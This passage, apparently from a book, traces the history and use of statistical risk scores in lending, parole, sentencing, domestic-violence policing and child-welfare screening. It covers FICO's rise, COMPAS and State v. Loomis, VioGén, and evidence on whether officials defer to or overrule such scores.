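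The credit bureaus did not welcome Fair Isaac's score. Fair Isaac appealed directly to the large banks and card companies, nearly all of which already used its custom scorecards, and they told the bureaus that they expected them to offer the score. TRW, the bureau that later became Experian, tried to back out of a contract at the last minute but returned under the threat of losing clients. From then on, a lender could order a report and a score from the same supplier.

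### The mortgage market

Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring years after card companies and car lenders did. In July 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from lenders, asked them to add credit bureau scores to their usual review of a borrower's credit history and to look most closely at applicants with low scores. That year it also introduced Loan Prospector, a program that weighs credit history together with other facts about the borrower and the loan.

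Freddie Mac senior vice president Ann Schnare explained the company's reasons in an American Banker interview, *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. She said the old guidelines contained some truth but gave underwriters no good way to weigh a strength against a weakness, or to see when several modest risks added up to a serious one. Freddie Mac had studied how actual mortgages performed and found that generic credit scores predicted performance well. It soon expected Loan Prospector to handle half of the loans it bought.

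Most American mortgage lenders want to sell their loans, and the buyers came to require one score. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022), which regulates the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said the two had required the model now called Classic FICO for nearly 20 years. A lender that preferred another measure had to keep the loan or find a different buyer. Investors, insurers and software firms had meanwhile built their own systems around the same score, so switching would have been expensive for any one lender, even if its own measure was better.

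Borrowers were the last to learn about the score. Mortgage brokers began to blame FICO when they told clients that a loan had fallen through, and California passed a disclosure law in 2000. Facing the threat of a federal rule as well, Fair Isaac opened a website where people could pay to see their own scores, and advertised it during the 2003 Super Bowl. Borrowers thus became users of the score too, since they could now track it and try to raise it.

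### Insurers and employers

Car insurers began to use credit histories to set prices in the 1990s. They found that people with worse credit tended to cost them more in claims, and they built special insurance scores from the same bureau data. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the political fight that followed. Insurers argued that the scores were fair because they predicted losses. Lawmakers accepted the prediction, but many wanted to know why somebody who paid a card bill late should be more likely to crash a car. They also asked whether people deserved the prices they were charged. They were more willing to accept the scores if bad credit seemed to come from carelessness, and they objected when it came from illness, divorce or a lost job. A number of states responded with exceptions for people whose credit had suffered from such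 events.

Employers who check credit usually see a version of the report without a score. For *The Art of Deciding with Data* (2019), Kiviat interviewed people who make hiring decisions and found that they had little idea what a late payment indicated about a future employee. So they tried to imagine what had happened in the applicant's life, or asked, and then judged whether the debts were excusable.

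An applicant can explain an old medical bill to an employer, but not to a lender that applies a score cut-off. Credit reports have less authority in hiring because employers have no common scale for interpreting them. This doesn't necessarily help the applicant, because her chances then depend on whether the interviewer finds her story sympathetic, and scoring was supposed to remove that kind of discretion.

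### Did scoring treat borrowers better?

As its defenders argue, scoring made decisions more consistent and easier to audit. It also reduced costs. Schnare, of Freddie Mac, claimed that cutting upfront costs by $400 would raise the number of African Americans who could qualify for a mortgage by 8%, though Freddie Mac was promoting its own scoring system at the time.

Access to credit widened as well. Under the old rules for mailing card offers, a bank listed its requirements and dropped anyone who failed a single one. With scores, it could weigh a weak point against several strong ones and accept people the rules would have excluded. One of the analysts told Poon that this gave credit to people who would not have had the nerve to ask a bank for a card. Poon's less favorable reading is that lenders now offered cards to people who had no wish or use for them. Both descriptions are probably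 true of many customers.

The main argument against scoring is that it carries past inequality forward. Fair Isaac never denied this, but argued that nobody should expect equal approval rates as long as income, property and education are unequal. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) supports both sides. It found that scores predicted repayment within every major racial and ethnic group, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers had much lower scores on average than white borrowers.

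Schnare said that Loan Prospector predicted equally well for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers and at every income. But in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores contain more random error for minority and low-income applicants, largely because these applicants have shorter or thinner credit files. A good borrower with a thin file is therefore more likely to fall below a cut-off by mistake, even if the formula treats every file identically. Errors in the files add to the problem, as does the legal procedure for disputing them.

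On balance, the evidence favours credit scoring over the loan officers it replaced, at least for predicting who will repay. It provides much weaker support for the score's authority in other decisions, or for the long near-monopoly that one company's formula held in the mortgage market.

### The mortgage standard in late 2026

For many years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not accept VantageScore, a rival to FICO sold by a company that the three credit bureaus own. A 2018 law called for competition, and in October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) approved two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Both can consider rent payments and how a borrower's debts have changed over time. FHFA originally planned to require both scores on every loan when available. In July 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, decided instead to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO.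 FHFA's *VantageScore 4.0 Implementation FAQ* describes this arrangement as an interim phase.

In April 2026, HUD and FHFA jointly announced in HUD's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* that the government's own mortgage insurer would also permit the two newer models. A pilot with 50 lenders began on 1 May. On 9 September, Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened the score to all its lenders for loans that go through its automated underwriting program. Fannie Mae later extended the choice to loans assessed by a human underwriter.

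Lenders have adopted VantageScore unevenly. *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that two of the largest, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket, each used it on more than 30% of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on one day in August. In *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026), a veteran of 44 years in the industry warns that the new score has a long way to go before it becomes standard. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of conventional applications in its program included a VantageScore in September. Some of those applications may still end in loans priced on FICO, so the score's share of finished loans is lower. VantageScore's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), show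 its share of securitised mortgages rising from 5% in September to over 20% in October. The September figure is hard to reconcile with the 9% reported for the pilot, but use has clearly grown.

The two scores can differ widely for the same person. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that a United Wholesale Mortgage executive cites borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the price of a loan, which in effect converted it to a FICO score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since dropped the deduction and apply one price table to both scores. A single table makes sense only if 700 represents the same risk on either scale. If lenders look at both scores and routinely use the higher one, a 700 will gradually come to mean a somewhat riskier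 borrower than it used to.

Credit scores remain in demand even though Fannie Mae removed the minimum score of 620 from its automated program for new applications from 16 November 2025. The software now assesses the risk itself, but lenders must still request scores for every borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, and the scores continue to affect what a loan costs.

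On 24 November 2026, FHFA published a timetable for replacing Classic FICO with FICO 10T, which would enter a pilot in December 2027 and become generally available in September 2028, when Classic FICO would retire. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, describes the dates as tentative. Until then, the woman who was refused a mortgage with a score of 610 can look for a lender that uses the other model. If her two scores differed as much as those of the borrowers in the executive's example, she would have a 676 there with the same payment history.

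## How did risk scores enter parole, prisons and sentencing?

Thirty years before Fair Isaac installed its first scorecards for lenders, a sociologist in Chicago applied a similar method to prisoners. Parole is early release under supervision, and a parole board, like a lender, has to predict how a person will behave. In Illinois in the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants made these predictions for a prison population of more than 7,000. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, recounts that they could not review every case and spent only two or three minutes with each prisoner they saw. The board's chairman asked three professors to study the system, and their 1928 report concluded that officials had more or less "guessed" men out of prison.

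### Burgess's 21 factors

One of the three, Ernest Burgess of the University of Chicago, wanted to replace the guessing with counting. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) describes his method. Burgess went through the files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three institutions, and noted 21 factors for each man, including his offence, criminal record, age, work history and "social type". The outcome he wanted to predict was an official parole violation. He divided the men by each factor in turn and compared each group's violation rate with the average for the institution, which was 28.4% at Joliet prison. A man earned one point for every factor on which his group's rate was below his institution's average. The points for work history at Joliet were as follows:

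| Work before prison | Violated parole | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 12.2% | 1 |
| Irregular | 24.3% | 1 |
| Casual | 30.3% | 0 |
| None | 44.4% | 0 |

The total could run from 0 to 21, and it separated the 1,000 Joliet men well.

| Total points | Men who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1 of 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 3 of 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 8 of 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 16 of 106 | 15.1% |
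| 11 | 25 of 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 30 of 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 126 of 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 57 of 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |

Only one man in the top band violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 in the bottom band. No single factor separated the men nearly as well. A 1923 study of Massachusetts files had looked at some sixty items one at a time and found almost none of them useful. The sociologist Hornell Hart replied that weak signs could be useful in combination, and that a parole board should be able to learn, for example, that 19% of past prisoners with the same score as the man under review had violated parole. Later tools often replaced the percentage with a word such as "high".

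Because the scoring was so simple, a man with irregular work earned the same point as a man with regular work, although men with irregular work violated parole twice as often. Burgess used the same men's files to set the points and to calculate the violation rates, so the table would probably fit later prisoners less well. Vold also complained that one man could easily fit several of the social types, which included hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster and farm boy, and that another researcher would probably have sorted the same files differently. He thought only a practical trial could settle whether such faults mattered.

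Illinois began using the method in its prisons in 1933 and kept versions of it for decades. According to Stevenson and Cox's *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), no other state used a parole prediction tool until the 1960s. They point out that nearly all of Burgess's factors were fixed by the day of sentencing, and that the only one about a man's conduct in prison was his punishment record. A reformed prisoner could therefore do very little to improve his score, even though parole boards were supposed to release people who had reformed.

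Stevenson and Cox trace risk scores to eugenic criminology, the belief that people with inborn defects commit most crime. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although he also thought a person's surroundings mattered a great deal. His assistant Clark Tibbitts later built a tool with "white marks" for favourable factors and "black marks" for unfavourable ones, and a prisoner got a black mark for being Black. Stevenson and Cox accept that these origins alone don't discredit today's tools.

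### Fewer factors and more authority

In the 1970s the federal parole board developed the Salient Factor Score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes it as part of an effort to structure discretion and make decisions more equal. Researchers began with more than sixty facts about federal prisoners released in 1970. They counted a release as a success if the person went two years without returning to prison for a parole violation or receiving a new sentence of sixty days or more. The score used nine items and ran from 0 to 11, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. The researchers left out some items that predicted failure, such as arrests that had not led to conviction, because they thought it wrong to hold these against a prisoner. They then checked the score on two further samples of prisoners.

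Illinois had given its parole board a prediction to consider. The federal board went further, using a table that combined the score with the seriousness of the offence to give a normal range of months to serve. Officials could go outside the range, but a 1976 law required them to give the prisoner written reasons, much as a loan officer has to justify lending below the cut-off.

Later revisions cut the number of items, and the score described in the U.S. Parole Commission's rules (2002) had six, all on criminal history. Harcourt finds the same narrowing across American criminal law, as officials dropped family, neighbourhood and social type and kept the prior record. Early signs of it appear in the parole table of Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck at Harvard, Burgess's main rivals. Four of its seven factors concerned earlier offences or breaches of prison rules, and Vold asked whether the Gluecks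 were simply assuming "once a criminal, always a criminal".

A shorter list has advantages, since a clerk can verify a conviction and a prisoner can dispute one, but nobody can verify that a man is a ne'er-do-well. Harcourt worries about race, and his book *Against Prediction*, which continues this history, argues that prediction tools entrench inequality and may not make the public safer. *History, Race, and Prediction*, Gross's (2008) review of the book, goes further and suggests that prediction in criminal law has always involved racial profiling. A criminal record also partly reflects where the police looked, so re-arrest is a flawed outcome to predict.

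In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015), Harcourt accepts that risk scores are politically useful, because a politician who wants to release prisoners can point to them for some protection if one of those released commits a crime. But Harcourt thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this advantage. The engineers Porter studied gained authority from their calculations in much the same way, by seeming to leave their own judgment out.

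### COMPAS

Defenders of scoring can fairly point to the weakness of unstructured judgment. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013), in an overview of tools for prisons and probation, notes that officials still often judged risk this way, despite evidence that it is not very accurate. But a score based on past convictions doesn't help a probation officer decide what to do with someone. Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, saw this problem in the 1930s and tried to measure prisoners' attitudes, which can change. He also collected prisoners' hunches about one another, an idea he worked out with Nathan Leopold, a prisoner convicted of murder. Later questionnaires combined a risk score with an assessment of needs, such as housing, work and treatment for addiction.

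COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, is one of these. Staff fill it in from a person's criminal file and an interview. The risk part of its report is a bar chart with three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation departments place people, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012.

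The name of a scale can mislead. For example, Wisconsin's guidance for staff explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at a young age, and has a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and Northpointe's guide encourages them to override it when they do.

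Evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. Northpointe's researchers found it satisfactory, and so did a New York state study, which put its accuracy at 71%. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. In 2010, a second California study gave the general scale 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the violence scale scored lower. Another study found that gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as the full COMPAS.

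### How the score reaches a judge

A risk score normally reaches the judge in the pre-sentence report, a document about the offender's history and circumstances that judges already use when they choose a sentence. In Wisconsin the Department of Corrections prepares the report and can attach its COMPAS results. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so nobody has to show that the tool would meet the trial standard for scientific evidence. The defendant may read and correct the report, but an unchallenged score goes before the judge along with the record of convictions.

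Erin Collins's *Punishing Risk* (2018) calls the use of risk scores in sentencing "off-label", the term Fourcade and Healy use for employers' credit checks. The makers of the tools warn that they did not design them for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. Some states had nevertheless written the tools into law by 2016. Kentucky requires judges to consider the results, and Ohio's prison department must select a single validated tool for purposes that include sentencing.

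The department that sends the score to the judge also runs the prisons, and after the hearing it uses the same tool for decisions about placement, treatment and supervision. The department can keep using the score even if the judge gives it no weight in sentencing.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that were high on all three scales. The department cautioned in the report that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person went to prison, but the prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation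 because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. He received six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentence on three grounds, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) considered in turn:

1. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score because Northpointe kept the formula secret.
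2. A defendant has a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares people with groups.
3. COMPAS takes gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it said that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. He and the judge had seen the same document. On individual sentencing, it held that a judge could consider a score alongside other information, though a score might not be acceptable if it determined the sentence. The court thought that using gender made the tool more accurate, and found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender.

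This answer on accuracy is the weakest part of the ruling. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but not whether 12 arrests should give somebody a risk score of 8 or 5. Similarly, a borrower who checks every payment on a credit report still doesn't know how much a late payment lowers the score.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits, along with five cautions:

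- Northpointe has treated its method as a trade secret, so the weights and calculations are not public.
- The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
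- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Two correct answers about fairness

The caution about minority offenders refers to a dispute that had begun weeks earlier. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have a high score. Northpointe answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different re-arrest rates, as these invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people show.

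| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 120 (30%) | 240 (30%) |
| Everyone not re-arrested | 520 | 640 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 240 (46%) | 80 (12.5%) |

People labeled "high risk" have a 60% chance of re-arrest in both groups, which is the kind of rate Northpointe compared. ProPublica compared how often people who were not re-arrested had been given the label, and that rate is 46% in group A and 12.5% in group B. More precise calculation can't settle which comparison matters more.

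As a result, neither side could show that the tool was simply broken, which mattered for the label's authority. The Wisconsin court cited the investigation, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted, but said it was in no position to evaluate the research. The court covered the dispute in a sentence of the warning, and COMPAS stayed in use.

### Can a warning do the job?

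The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Its own case gives some reason for doubt. The trial judge already had the department's written caution that scores should not determine whether a person goes to prison, and mentioned the score when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court nevertheless found that he had given it "little or no weight". It relied largely on his later statement that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without it. That may well be true, given Loomis's record, but he made the statement when defending the sentence against a challenge. (Field studies give better evidence on how judges respond to scores.)

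The judge also explained that Loomis's history and the nature of his crimes pointed to a high risk, and that the score "reinforced" this. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. A judge who reads about 12 arrests and then sees a high score that partly reflects them counts some of the same evidence twice. None of the five cautions covers this double counting, which also weakens the rule about independent reasons, because a judge can nearly always cite the record that helped to produce the score.

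Every defendant's report also carries the same cautions. They may lead a judge to trust all scores a little less, but they can't show whether a particular defendant's score is wrong, or whether an 8 should count as a 7 or a 4. The limits are hard to apply as well. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but may use it to divert low-risk offenders who would otherwise go there. These uses are hard to tell apart when an offender is refused diversion, and so goes to prison, because of a high score.

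Two justices who agreed with the result shared some of this unease. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, since the main opinion had used the words interchangeably. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which would have required more of them than reading a standard notice. She added that the court itself had not understood COMPAS and had received few answers to its questions at the hearing. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining the tool.

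The ruling helped defendants somewhat. It gave their lawyers an official list of the tool's faults, and a judge who mentions a score now has to justify the sentence without it, whereas officials using the federal parole table had to give reasons for departing from the number. But the defendant still has to show what is wrong with the score.

### Ewert v. Canada

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada put more of that burden on the institution in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to the psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess him. He argued that no research had established that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

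The trial judge agreed with Ewert, after hearing expert testimony that no evidence showed the tools were as accurate for Indigenous prisoners as for others. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2016. According to Law Times' *Assessment tools administered to Aboriginal inmates breached ss. 7 and 15*, the court held that Ewert had to prove the tools gave inaccurate results, and that a lack of evidence for their accuracy was not enough. A prisoner could hardly meet that standard, since it would take a large study of other prisoners' records.

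The Supreme Court took a different approach. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The court held that the results of the tools are also "information", as Law Times reports, so the duty is not limited to facts such as dates and convictions. It declared that the service had breached this duty. According to the court staff's summary of the case, prison authorities "must show" that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

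Wisconsin had a similar gap, because nobody had validated COMPAS on the state's own population. The Wisconsin court only required a warning that mentioned the gap, while the Canadian court found a breach of the law. The rulings don't contradict each other, since Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, while Ewert won on a specific statute and lost his constitutional claims. The Canadian ruling was also narrow. It let the service comply by testing the tools properly or by no longer using them for Indigenous prisoners, and it did not find that Ewert's own scores were wrong. But it treated an inference as a record that the institution must be able to defend, a duty that a warning to the reader does not impose.

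### In use in 2026

Stevenson and Cox reported in January 2026 that many American states still use risk tools and that judges consult them about bail, sentencing, parole and the conditions of probation.

The Salient Factor Score was also still in use in February 2026, when federal regulations applied it to parole decisions for people imprisoned under the laws of Washington, D.C. The score now goes up to 10. Someone with 8 or more is a "very good risk" and gets no extra points. A lower score adds points to a total that also includes two other categories, and that total helps determine a range of months to serve.

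Unlike Burgess's method, the D.C. rules give some weight to what a prisoner does in prison. The range is meant for prisoners with an ordinary record in prison programmes, and those who refuse to take part can generally expect to serve a term in its upper half.

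## Do officials follow the label, or overrule it?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had a risk score, a written caution about it and the freedom to set it aside, and nobody knows for certain how much the score influenced him. Police officers, child welfare workers and bail judges are often in the same position. Some follow the tool almost every time, while others overrule it in most cases. Much of the difference seems to come from the conditions they work under, such as who has to explain a decision, who is blamed for a mistake and how much time they have to think.

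### VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man who has attacked his partner is to attack her again. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and it covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the violence has worsened in the last six months. The software grades the danger as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women whose cases are graded extreme get police protection around the clock, while those graded low get little more than follow-up calls.

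In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. The Star, which reprinted a New York Times investigation of the system, reports that Hemid was tired during the questioning and wanted to go home. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

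Officers are trained to overrule the grade when the evidence supports a different one, but they accept it about 95% of the time. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces this figure to a 2014 study. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) attributes it to an audit by the Eticas Foundation, and Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same number. All three may be repeating one old measurement. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the police or the courts use the grades.

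The New York Times also collected the grades of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed, using reports from a Spanish judicial agency. VioGén had graded 55 of them negligible or low. (Some later accounts say 55 of 247. That is the number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry has not disclosed the grades of them all.)

This is 56% of the 98, but about 83% of the women with active cases in 2024 had grades that meant little risk. If those were the two lowest grades, women graded medium or above made up about 17% of the cases and 44% of the killings, so the grades did carry some information. The comparison is rough, because the killings happened over many years and protection may have saved some of the women with higher grades. The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner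 committed others. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, though that doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the software.

In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version, VioGén 2, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Officers have to enter more information, agencies can share it more easily, and some women get a personal protection plan. Officials described the changes as part of a long-planned update. Sanz Gallardo hopes they will give officers more room for their own judgment, but most of the changes affect how the software calculates a grade, and an officer can still accept a wrong one.

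### What a 95% agreement rate can mean

Keeping the grade 95% of the time looks like deference, and it may be. But an officer who would have chosen the same grade without the software also counts as accepting it. Suppose that two police stations each handle 1,000 cases. (These figures are invented.)

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own view matches the grade | 950 | 600 |
| Officer disagrees but keeps the grade | 0 | 350 |
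| Officer disagrees and changes the grade | 50 | 50 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **95%** | **95%** |
| Disagreements in which the officer gives way | 0% | 87.5% |

Stations A and B have the same acceptance rate, but the software changes nothing at A, while at B officers accept its grade in 350 cases that they would have graded differently. The rate is even harder to interpret for VioGén, because the officer who accepts the grade also entered the answers that produced it and could have steered the result, as some Polish job counsellors did.

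To tell whether officials agree with a label or defer to it, researchers have to find out what they would have decided without it. The simplest way is to have officers write down their own grade before they see the software's, then count how often they change it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, recommends that officers grade first in everyday police work too. But writing down a grade may make officers reluctant to change it, so a better trial would also hide the label in a random half of the cases and compare decisions between the two halves.

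Officials are deferring to a score if they follow it as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so wrong scores would give the clearest test. No ethics board would let researchers deliberately show false scores to child protection staff, but a software fault in one American county caused staff there to see them.

### The Allegheny glitch

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff "screen in" the reports they want investigated and "screen out" the rest. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records on welfare, criminal justice and health. Its first version predicted whether a child would enter foster care and whether someone would report the family again. Scores run from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest one for any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a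 "mandatory" flag, which meant only a supervisor could screen the report out.

For more than a year, some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, and the staff did not know this. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

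Staff screened in 66% of the reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, as caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

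The staff did take the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, but they chose different ones. They screened in 71% of the reports that met the standard for a mandatory flag, up from 58% before the tool.

This is the best evidence that officials can use a score without deferring to it, but the glitch was an easy test in one respect, because the zeros affected only the score. Staff had heard the call, and they could open the county's records and read the history that the score had missed. If the records themselves had been wrong, the score and the file would have agreed, and only the call could have made staff suspicious.

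Staff also corrected less for scores that were too high, so their review helped families with falsely high scores less than it helped children with falsely low ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its score was too low than if it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high.

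### In the meeting room

Douglas County, Colorado, tested a similar tool and filmed its staff while they used it. Small teams of caseworkers there meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly assigned which teams saw the tool's score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

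The tool used 460 facts from child welfare and public benefit records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and turned the result into a score from 1 to 20. Any score under 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. The screen showed these percentages beside the score, but in the transcripts the caseworkers discussed only the score.

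The teams had instructions to discuss each report and reach a view before they looked at the score, so the transcripts show how the score affected an existing opinion, and usually it didn't change it. When the score matched their view, caseworkers remarked that it "sounds about right" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that agreed with them. Scores in the middle frustrated caseworkers, because they had to say yes or no and a 12 didn't support either answer. One called it "a very neutral number". Caseworkers sometimes made a game of guessing the score, and they expected a high one if the family had a long record.

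When a score contradicted them, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past, or could not account for a recent divorce or a parent who had stopped taking medication. They were partly right, since the tool didn't use the new report, but few of them knew which records went into the score, so some of their criticism was guesswork. One team relied partly on such guesswork when it screened out a child with a score of 19.

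Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uneasy and alerted the colleagues handling that case. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the rate of changed decisions among scored reports is higher than 2 in 207. A regression showed no link between scores and decisions, although a weak link would be hard to detect in so small a sample. The teams also knew that researchers were watching, which may have affected their decisions.

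### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

American judges have overruled risk tools on a much larger scale. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. It also made release without a money bond the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for this group would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge overruled the default in about two-thirds of cases. Some judges granted release without a money bond to more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

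According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. The overall release rate changed less, presumably because many of these defendants would have paid and gone home anyway. More than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor behind the finding, said judges were returning to their old ways.

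Virginia introduced a risk score into sentencing in 2002 to keep the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft and fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines otherwise recommended incarceration. The share of these offenders who received a lighter alternative went from 34% to 33%. When the score recommended an alternative, the median judge granted it in only about 40% of cases.

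Virginia's judges did take the score into account. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. These offenders were nearly alike, but only those on one side had the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off must come from it. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Across the state, lighter sentences for people with low scores and heavier ones for people with high scores offset each other, so the total hardly changed even though individual sentences did.

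Judges also consistently departed from the score in favor of young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, when full compliance with the tool would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) take such patterns as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing crime. They found no detectable gain in public safety from the tool.

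Some judges use a score to defend a choice they would have made anyway, rather than deferring to it or overruling it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 study based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively at bail hearings to justify harsh conditions while under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. Someone reading the transcript of such a hearing may conclude that the score decided the case, even though the judge would have ignored a lower score.

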